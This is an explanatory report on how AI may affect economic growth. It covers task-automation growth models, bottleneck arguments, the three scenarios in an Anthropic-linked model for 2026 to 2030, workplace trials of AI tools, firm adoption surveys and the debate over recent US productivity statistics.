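Task accounting is reliable for small changes, but it misses how tasks depend on each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a model without this dependence, in which machines take over one task after another and the economy can always make up for a shortage of one task with more of the others. Growth in output per worker is then *g* / (1 − *α*), where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. If *g* is 1% a year, raising *α* from 40% to 80% raises growth from 1.7% to 5%.

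That model does not fit history. Machines have been taking over work for more than 150 years, yet for most of the twentieth century neither the growth rate nor capital's share of income rose. Aghion and colleagues explain this with an observation by the economist William Baumol. As farms and factories became more productive, food and manufactured goods became cheap, and people spent a growing share of their income on services that had not become cheaper, such as teaching and nursing. Growth then depended increasingly on the work that was hardest to make more productive.

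The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI suddenly did 30% of all work for free and people needed every task in fixed proportions, the workers who had done that 30% would move to the other 70%, and output would rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If buyers could shift a little towards whatever had become cheap, output would rise further. In general, the factor is [1/(1 − *x*)]^(1/(1−σ)), where *x* is the share of work that AI does for free and σ, the elasticity, is below 1.

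| Share of work AI does for free | Output when σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | Output when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no limit, because the economy could run on the free tasks alone. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, though they note that estimates fall on both sides of 1.

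The table shows the limit on how rich AI can make a country, but the growth rate depends on how long the change takes. Doubling output over 15 years adds about 5% a year to ordinary growth, and doubling it over four years adds nearly 20%. Someone who believes in bottlenecks can still expect a period of very fast growth if firms hand over a third of all work to AI within a few years.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

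Korinek and colleagues combine task accounting with bottlenecks, the supply of capital and the time workers take to find new jobs. In their model, which covers 2026 to 2030, AI can directly affect the work of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62% of American workers, but not the work of builders, cleaners, cooks and others. They run the model with three sets of inputs and do not assign probabilities to them.

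| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often workers or firms use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
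| GDP growth over the latest year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The top three rows matter most for growth. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work that people do with AI or that AI does alone. This share is about 1.4% in mid-2026 in every scenario. By 2030 it reaches 4% in the modest scenario (doubling about every 28 months), 12% in the substantial one (about every 13 months) and 30% in the extreme one (about every 9 to 10 months). Because all three paths start from the same place, they hardly differ before the end of 2027. Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however good it is.

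More than half of the extra GDP comes from investment. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity is only 3.1% higher than it would have been without AI. That is 0.51 percentage points a year over six years, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. GDP rises by 8.3% because the economy also has 14% more capital, and capital earns roughly 40% of income. The extreme scenario requires 56% more capital by 2030, including data centres, chips and the capital other workers need. Korinek and colleagues assume that a higher return on capital will attract this investment. If investors responded only a third as strongly, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage would be lower than without AI.

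The 15% is the growth rate in the single year when adoption is rising fastest. The model ends there, so it does not show whether growth could stay at that level. In the longer run, AI would run out of office work to take over, and physical tasks would limit the economy until robots could do them too.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives a GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, almost exactly the same as in the substantial scenario. The answers varied widely, and 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time on a task that suited it.

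### Five conditions for double-digit growth

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, September 2026), published within days of the Institute's paper, argues that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It responds to forecasts such as Amodei's 10% to 15% and Aschenbrenner's 30%, and to the advice of Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and accept that its abilities are exploding, but they doubt such fast growth for economic reasons.

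Moll and Imas suggest considering how rich a country will be before considering its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows 16.6% a year. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which would be more than twice the recent rate.

Moll and Imas concede that a textbook model easily produces explosive growth. If machines can do all the work, the economy no longer runs short of workers, and its growth rate is the share of output it invests, times the yearly output from each dollar of machines, minus the rate at which machines lose value. An economy that invests 25% of its output, gets 29 cents a year from each dollar of machines and loses 5% of their value a year grows about 2%. If AI raised the 29 cents to a dollar, growth would be 20%. But if the machines were chips that lost 20% of their value each year, growth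 would be only 5%. Moll and Imas argue that the explosive results depend on five assumptions that must all hold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sees fast automation happening across the whole economy. Its *AI in 2040* describes adoption as extraordinarily fast and the expected obstacles as mostly absent so far. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Social Europe that the need to check AI's work is a large obstacle, and he therefore expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did in the decade after 1995. One of his examples is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which in April 2026 had to answer for a court filing in which the opposing lawyers had found many invented citations.

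Frey calls the work of checking AI output the "verification tax", and it acts as a bottleneck within a single task. If a lawyer takes ten hours to write a contract but four to check one that AI drafted in a minute, AI saves about 60% of the time. A model that drafted ten times faster would save almost no more, so further savings would require a more reliable model or a faster way of checking. The tax should be lowest where a computer can test the result, as with much software, and highest where errors surface years later.

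**Continued spending on whatever AI automates.** Baumol's point applies here too. Moll and Imas expect people to go on paying for messy jobs, for goods whose value lies in dealing with a person, and for things that depend on scarce physical inputs. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, goes further in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), arguing that "solved problems are not the drivers of growth". On this view, growth comes from meeting new needs, so an economy that could produce unlimited reports and software would still have to find something else that people wanted. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the labour needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. People did not light their homes ten thousand times more brightly as a result, and electricity generation is now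 about 2% of British GDP.

Coyle's example shows a limit on how long an input can drive growth more than on how much growth it can bring. In the table of free work above, AI ends up with none of the economy's spending because it costs nothing, yet output has doubled. An input whose price has collapsed can be a tiny share of GDP and still have supplied a great deal of growth while its price was falling. Growth after that depends on new products. Coyle accepts that AI has immense potential for discovery, and adds that its effect on growth will depend on how much people value what it discovers.

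Growth from AI depends on buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. In the Institute's extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are almost exactly the same as they would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Owners of capital, or firms building more of it, would therefore have to do nearly all the additional buying. Owners might spend or reinvest the money, but firms will build data centres only if they expect customers. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that lay-offs reduce spending enough to cause a slump, so their model cannot test whether there would be enough buyers and investment.

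**No great damage from AI-driven cyber attacks.** An economy that would have grown by 15% in a year but loses 5% of its output to attacks grows by about 9%. The Institute's model leaves out this kind of damage as well.

**Explosive technological progress, because AI automates research.** The dispute is sharpest over this condition, partly because the Institute's model seems to contradict Moll and Imas. It reaches 15% growth for a year although faster research adds less than 1% to productivity, so double-digit growth may not require all five conditions, at least briefly. Moll and Imas could reply that the extreme scenario simply assumes AI will more than double productivity on each task by 2030, and that AI could hardly improve that fast without automating its own development. Anthropic seems to agree, since its summary for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes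 the extreme scenario as likely to come from AI systems that improve themselves.

### Automated research and the case for explosive growth

The technologists' main reply is that AI will produce ideas as well as goods. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth kept accelerating. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since companies can build more AI workers as fast as they can pay for chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that this workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a short period would bring a further jump in output. They consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and conclude that growth could plausibly become about ten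 times faster.

Some forecasts follow directly from assuming that AI can eventually do everything. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh calculated in 2024 that full automation within 20 years would raise growth to about 18% a year, according to Tom Cunningham's collection *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Wages would fall by about 85%. With no human tasks left to act as a bottleneck, the result depends almost entirely on whether full automation happens.

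Partial automation can also produce fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in Epoch's model may pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. This is consistent with the table above, where 30% of work done for free over four years gives about the same rate. Growth of more than 30% in the model requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. With its default settings, the model predicts 23% growth in 2027. Epoch's own researchers consider this extremely unlikely, so adoption or investment probably rises too quickly in the model.

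Why does research matter so little in the Institute's model? Korinek and colleagues use a standard equation in which new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. If *A* is the stock of ideas and *R* is the spending on research, the stock grows at a rate proportional to

*R* / *A*^2.86

When the stock of ideas is 1% larger, it takes 2.86% more research to keep it growing at the same rate. In the model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so 32% more GDP brings 32% more research. That would eventually make the stock of ideas 10% larger, but this takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

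The same equation implies that growth would become explosive if each 1% gain in ideas brought more than 2.86% more research. The supply of human researchers cannot respond that strongly, but the supply of AI researchers might, because a better algorithm lets the same chips run more of them and better models earn money for more chips. Korinek and colleagues leave out the link from new ideas to better automation and say their figure for research is probably a lower bound. In a separate 2026 paper with Tom Davidson and others, Korinek found that research could drive an explosive acceleration.

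Bottlenecks apply to research too. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a scientist who must read papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the reading, the pipetting still takes as long as before. Research on AI has fewer physical steps, but it needs computing power for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times more computing power would make the programme about five times faster. If that is right, a company that added thousands of automated researchers but no chips would soon have most of them waiting for experiments to finish.

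Mathematical research needs no laboratory and usually no large experiments. One speaker in Epoch's *AI in 2040* would not be surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. Such results are strong evidence that AI can do original research, but weaker evidence that it will speed up research on drugs or batteries, where candidates must still go through trials or manufacturing.

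In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also points out that growth accelerated about as much when people took up farming, and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Those countries could buy machines and copy methods that already existed, which the richest country cannot do. But a firm that adopts an existing AI model is also using something others have already invented, so the comparison is partly valid while adoption lasts.

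*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that some of the people in this dispute agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win $60,000. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Under the Institute's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win in 2030. The bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher, since they would win only if their investments and those of nearly everyone they know were already soaring, when the money would be worth less to them.

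## Trials, adoption and company results, 2023 to 2026

Most task-based forecasts of growth from AI start from experiments, most of which show that AI helps people a lot. But most executives surveyed about their whole companies report no effect on productivity. Both can be true, because a worker who writes emails twice as fast gains little if emails take an hour a week.

### Trials on single tasks

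*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The supplier had only two trainers and the company had paid for a limited number of users, so agents on the same team got the tool months apart, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. This let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with similar agents who did not yet have it.

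Agents had been solving about two problems an hour, and the tool raised that by 15% on average. Less skilled agents gained 30%, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The supplier had given extra weight to top performers' chats when it trained the model, so the tool probably taught newcomers what the best agents already knew. Managers chose who got the tool, which would have inflated the result if they had picked the strongest workers first. But the estimated gain grew when the researchers used the date each worker's team started using the tool instead of the date the worker did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

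Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviewed many other trials for a US Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026). He reports that ChatGPT cut the time 453 college-educated workers spent on writing tasks by about 40% and raised quality by 18%. Programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company completed about 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant. In a trial published in April 2026, 137 law students used either an AI system that looks up legal sources or an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. They were 50% to 130% more productive on five of six legal tasks.

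AI can also make results worse. Management consultants using GPT-4 worked 25% faster on 18 tasks that suited it. On a task the researchers had picked because GPT-4 would handle it badly, consultants using it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without AI.

METR (2026) describes two trials it ran with programmers. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source software they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

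The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster. People can also underestimate the gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with one in which freelancers wrote a small standard program 56% faster with an AI assistant but guessed that the gain was about 35%. The freelancers had a self-contained task, whereas METR's programmers worked on large projects where they had far more context than the AI.

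### Trials of AI agents

During 2025 many programmers started using agents, which read files, change them and run tests with little supervision. That August, METR began a new trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range of 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

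METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put some off. The trial therefore missed many cases in which AI probably helps most. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

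Self-reports give much higher numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI tools in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. Large gains in speed can also bring a company little value, as when an agent quickly writes a test that nobody would have paid a person to write.

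### Working without AI after getting used to it

A shortage of AI does more harm if people cannot go back to their old methods, and the trials offer some evidence on this. In the customer-support study, agents who had been using the assistant still solved problems faster during its outages than they had before getting it. This was especially true of those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they had evidently learned from it.

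In a trial that Rinehart describes, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with GPT-4. After the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that acted as a tutor gave students the same help during practice and avoided most of the later harm. An employer who wants staff to cope without AI therefore has reason to care whether the tool explains its answers or only supplies them.

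### Who counts as a user

The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, whereas the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88% in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of this gap to who answered the surveys. The Census Bureau samples 200,000 firms to represent all American business, so few of them are large corporations. McKinsey uses a convenience sample of people it could easily reach, many of whom work at large corporations. The Census figure is therefore the better estimate of how many firms use AI, while McKinsey's mostly describes large companies.

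Measured adoption also depends on how a survey defines use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. They showed the executives a list of technologies that included text generation, robots and self-driving vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. By this definition, 69% of firms and 78% of American ones used AI, but only 41% of all firms used language models to generate text.

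The American figure is also weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. This weighting cannot explain the whole difference from the Census figure, which was 18% in December 2025. Weighting the February 2024 Census results by employment raised the share of users only from 5% to 9%. Differences in the technologies listed and the people surveyed probably account for much of the rest.

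Survey estimates of AI use at work depend on how often someone must use it to count as a user. Gallup found in the last quarter of 2025 that 50% of employed Americans had used AI at work at some point but only 13% used it every day. The Pew Research Center found that 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI in September 2025. The share who use AI daily is a better guide to how much it could have changed output than the share who have ever used it.

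### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had changed sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years, offering five answers from a large fall to a large rise. Executives at 89% of firms reported no effect. When the researchers converted the answers into numbers, the average gain was 0.29%. Executives expected a further gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.3%. The American and British panels have predicted their own firms' sales fairly well in the past, but few of their members probably have much experience forecasting the effects of a technology like this.

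Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Asked directly, the executives said on average that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. They also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees, and the average gain in revenue per worker calculated from those estimates was only 0.6%.

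| | Gain the executives reported | Gain implied by their answers on revenue and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

By either method, the median firm gained nothing in 2025.

Both columns come from the same executives' judgement of what AI did, not from company accounts, although Baslandze and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between perceived and measured productivity. They think the gap probably arises because revenue takes time to respond. The gain the executives reported for 2025 equals the revenue gain they expected for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year, but the 2026 figure is only a forecast.

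There are at least two other explanations. The executives may overrate AI, as METR's programmers did, or firms may have passed the gain on to customers. If every accounting firm prepares tax returns 10% more cheaply and competition lowers fees by the same amount, each accountant produces more but brings in no more revenue. In that case the 1.8% would be closer to the truth, and the economy would be gaining more from AI than the firms that pay for it.

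### What company and payroll data show

Some researchers use data that do not depend on opinions of AI. Rinehart describes a study by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, which found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%. Well-run firms tend to adopt AI earlier, so simply comparing firms would overstate AI's effect by including the effects of good management. The researchers therefore predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, which its managers could not influence. This method would still overstate the gain if the kinds of firm that adopted AI quickly in America were growing faster for other reasons. Medium-sized and large firms had most of the gains, and the effect on small firms was not statistically significant.

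Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, matched survey responses from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 with payroll records. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including programmers, teachers, accountants and office clerks. They found no difference between chatbot users and non-users in how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits earned no more as a result.

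The study did not measure output, so chatbots may still have raised it. An employer might keep the whole gain as profit, and few employers can see exactly how much faster a chatbot makes one clerk. But the study also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, and found no difference in employment or total wages. If AI had given the first group a decisive advantage, one would expect some of its workplaces to have added workers at the expense of the second group, unless they needed correspondingly fewer workers for the same output. As of December 2024, Danish employment showed no sign that firms without AI were losing out to rivals. That may have changed, since the data predate the spread of agents.

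### Why gains shrink between the task and the company

The simplest reason is that most people do not use AI much. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and American employees who answered similar questions averaged about 1.8. The table shows how much more someone would produce in a 40-hour week if AI sped up only the hours they spent using it and they put all the saved time into equally useful work. The first gain is the customer-support result, the second is the equivalent of the 40% time saving on writing tasks, and the third is the tripled speed in METR's survey.

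| Hours of AI use a week | 15% more output per hour | 67% more output per hour | Three times the output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 8.3% | 25% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 33% | 100% |

At 1.5 hours of use a week, gains that look large in a trial become small, and in the first two columns they are about as large as the gains executives report. But use is growing, and among British executives it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. Hours will also become a worse measure of use as agents spread, because an agent can work for hours while its user does something else.

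Checking and rework offset part of the time AI saves. Suppose a code change takes five hours to write and one hour to review. If AI halves the writing time but doubles the reviewing time, because there is more code and nobody on the team wrote it, the total falls from 6 hours to 4.5, a saving of 25%. If someone later spends another hour fixing a bug, the saving falls to 8%.

There is some evidence that this happens. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. By May 2026, individual programmers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than output. This does not mean that AI had slowed the teams down, because review may have started from a small base, as in the example. Outside programming, the best evidence is from Denmark, where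 quality checks, ethics and compliance made up about 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly dealing with their students' use of it.

Workers may rest during some of the time they save, but this is unlikely to explain most of the missing gain. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, though people may not want to admit to taking breaks. Nobody has measured how much the other tasks were worth. Rinehart describes a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms in which those who used an AI tool spent 31% less time on email but the same amount of time in meetings. Workers can decide alone to answer emails faster, but they need the agreement of everyone in a meeting to cut it.

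That is one reason firms may need to invest in more than the AI itself. Researchers at Slovakia's central bank found that AI raised output most for staff in routine jobs, although it was better suited to non-routine tasks. They calculated that reassigning tasks accordingly could raise total output by more than 7%. Training seems to matter too. In the study of 12,000 firms, each extra percentage point of spending on staff training raised AI's effect on productivity by about 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for spending on software.

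In Denmark, 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, provided its own chatbot and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily, and 19% of users saved more than an hour a day. These comparisons are observational, and employers may encourage AI where it is most useful anyway. Pay and employment did not change even at workplaces that did all three.

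The J-curve, in which firms give up output now to reorganise for later, could explain weak results at companies that are rebuilding their work around AI, but it explains little about the typical firm, which spends too little on AI for the effect to be large. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million, and the median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $35,000. Even if each of those dollars came with four dollars of uncounted investment in training and reorganisation, the uncounted investment would be about 0.3% of revenue. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, calls adoption "widespread but shallow".

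## National productivity statistics, 2022 to 2026

Most executives report little gain from AI so far, but US productivity growth has picked up. By Syverson's figures, output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Over four years, the faster rate leaves output per hour about 2.8% higher than the old rate would have. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the increase.

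### Why a single year proves little

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that nonfarm business productivity had grown 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 2.4% because newer data showed higher output. The table also includes two earlier releases.

| Quarter | Growth in the quarter, as an annual rate | Growth over the previous year |
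|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025, first estimate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourth quarter 2025, first estimate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Third quarter 2026, first estimate | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter 2026, revised | 4.9% | 2.4% |

An annual rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a full year, so it magnifies any error in the quarterly figure about fourfold. The December revision looks large in the middle column but amounts to about 0.3% more output per hour.

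Productivity growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by about a percentage point, for reasons unrelated to technology. Chance alone can easily move a four-year average by half a point. A pickup of 0.7 points over four years therefore falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

The pandemic made the figures even harder to read. Suppose eight of an economy's ten workers each produce $80 of output an hour, and the other two, who work in restaurants, each produce $20. The average is $68. If the restaurants close, the average rises 18% to $80, though no worker has become more productive, and it falls again when they reopen. Something like this happened in 2020, and statisticians struggled to measure it. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, reported a revision that raised productivity growth in the second quarter of 2020 from an annual rate of 10.3% to 17.9%.

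According to the December release, output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, just before the pandemic. The pickup therefore does not come from measuring from a low point in 2022. This also implies that growth was already faster than in the 2010s before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The average since 1947 is 2.2% in the same release, which makes the 2010s look like the unusual period.

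Changes in who is employed can still distort average output per hour. Because beginners usually produce less, a firm that stops hiring them raises its average even if AI does none of their work. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, one study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers after language models arrived. Calculations of total factor productivity reduce this distortion by counting an experienced worker's hour as more input than a beginner's.

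### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

Output per hour also rises when people simply work harder, or when a factory runs its machines for more of the day. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the regional branches of the US central bank, publishes a measure of total factor productivity that tries to remove this:

adjusted growth = growth in output − growth in labour and capital − growth in how intensively firms use them

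Nobody observes the last term directly, so the bank infers it from the length of the working week, using a method that the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball developed. A firm that needs more output quickly will usually lengthen hours, speed up work and run its machines longer at the same time, so changes in hours per worker are a clue to the other two. If a furniture maker's output rises 5% while its labour and capital rise 2%, its total factor productivity appears to rise 3%. If a longer working week suggests that workers and machines were 2% busier in each hour, adjusted growth is only 1%.

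*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that adjusted total factor productivity grew only 0.07% over the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%. Luck attributes the whole difference to people and equipment working harder. This is an overstatement, because output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment or education, and total factor productivity excludes those gains. The series is also erratic from year to year and, like other official measures, misses the uncounted investment in the J-curve. Still, a figure near zero is some evidence against the view that AI has already made the whole economy more efficient.

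### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the productivity take-off had begun. The evidence, as Fortune reported it, was that the US government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson calling high output with far less labour "the hallmark of productivity growth". He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade.

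In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth over the year to the fourth quarter at 2.8%, consistent with the estimate. The jobs revision contributed only about a quarter of a percentage point of that, because the 403,000 jobs it removed were about 0.25% of American payrolls. The figures do not show what caused the growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* pointed out that spending on AI infrastructure could account for the growth in GDP, and that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

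Brynjolfsson's own account of who benefits also makes a large national effect hard to believe so far. He found many businesses use AI minimally, while a small group of "power users" hand whole sequences of work to agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. If those users were 2% of all workers, each would have to raise output by a further 35% every year to add 0.7 points to national growth. He said confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

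Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics relied on the narrower fact that output in the information and communication technology industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. An effect of AI should appear in those industries first, since programmers are among its heaviest users. But those industries also sell AI, and a company can earn much more from selling computing power without hiring many people.

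### The case for other causes

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and thought the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. Syverson also doubts that AI started the pickup, because investment in AI was still tiny in 2022. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often at the time, and both can raise productivity by moving workers to better firms. He adds that the longer the pickup lasts, the more likely it is that AI is helping.

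The size of the pickup is another reason for doubt. Korinek and colleagues' estimates of how much people use AI and how much it helps them implied a total gain of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026, which would explain between a tenth and a seventh of the extra 2.8%. The gain is also about as large as the statisticians' December revision, so AI could be raising productivity by that much without anyone being able to detect it in the national total.

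Luck's explanation is that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let their workforces shrink to a normal size. Output per hour rises only until this adjustment ends. In Luck's figures, output has grown about as fast since 2022 as it did from 2013 to 2019, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. During the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000. Hours later grew least in the industries that had held on to the most workers.

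If firms had been carrying many idle workers in 2022, output per hour should have been unusually low then. But *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study for the Kansas City Fed, shows that it was already above its pre-pandemic trend and has since moved further above it. Shedding surplus workers would explain a return to trend better than a continued rise above it. The comparison with the 1990s is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the American workforce was growing much faster then. When few new workers are available, even a real improvement in technology may show up as steady output from fewer hours than expected.

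In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts that US lawmakers use, added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline for the first time. Under the CBO's published rule of thumb, if growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than expected, federal deficits increase by about $300 billion over ten years.

### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased more in industries that use it heavily. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, then compared that change with the share of the sector's companies that use AI, weighted by employment. A sector's contribution is its own productivity growth times its share of all hours worked, so a sector with 10% of the hours and 3% growth contributes 0.3 percentage points.

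Productivity growth tended to speed up more in sectors that used more AI, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. Much of the weakness came from retail, where growth sped up sharply despite little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson admits that dropping retail is living "dangerously". Almost any set of twenty or so points has one whose removal improves the fit, and there is no principled reason to exclude this sector. Earlier computers also transformed retail, so its gains may come partly from older technology.

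Çakır Melek and Miller used more detailed industries and data up to mid-2025. From late 2023, an industry with an AI adoption rate ten percentage points higher had productivity growth about two percentage points a year faster. But some industries that use AI heavily, such as data processing and software publishing, were already growing fast before ChatGPT. When they looked at how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had risen since the 2010s, AI adoption explained only about 3% of the differences between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's.

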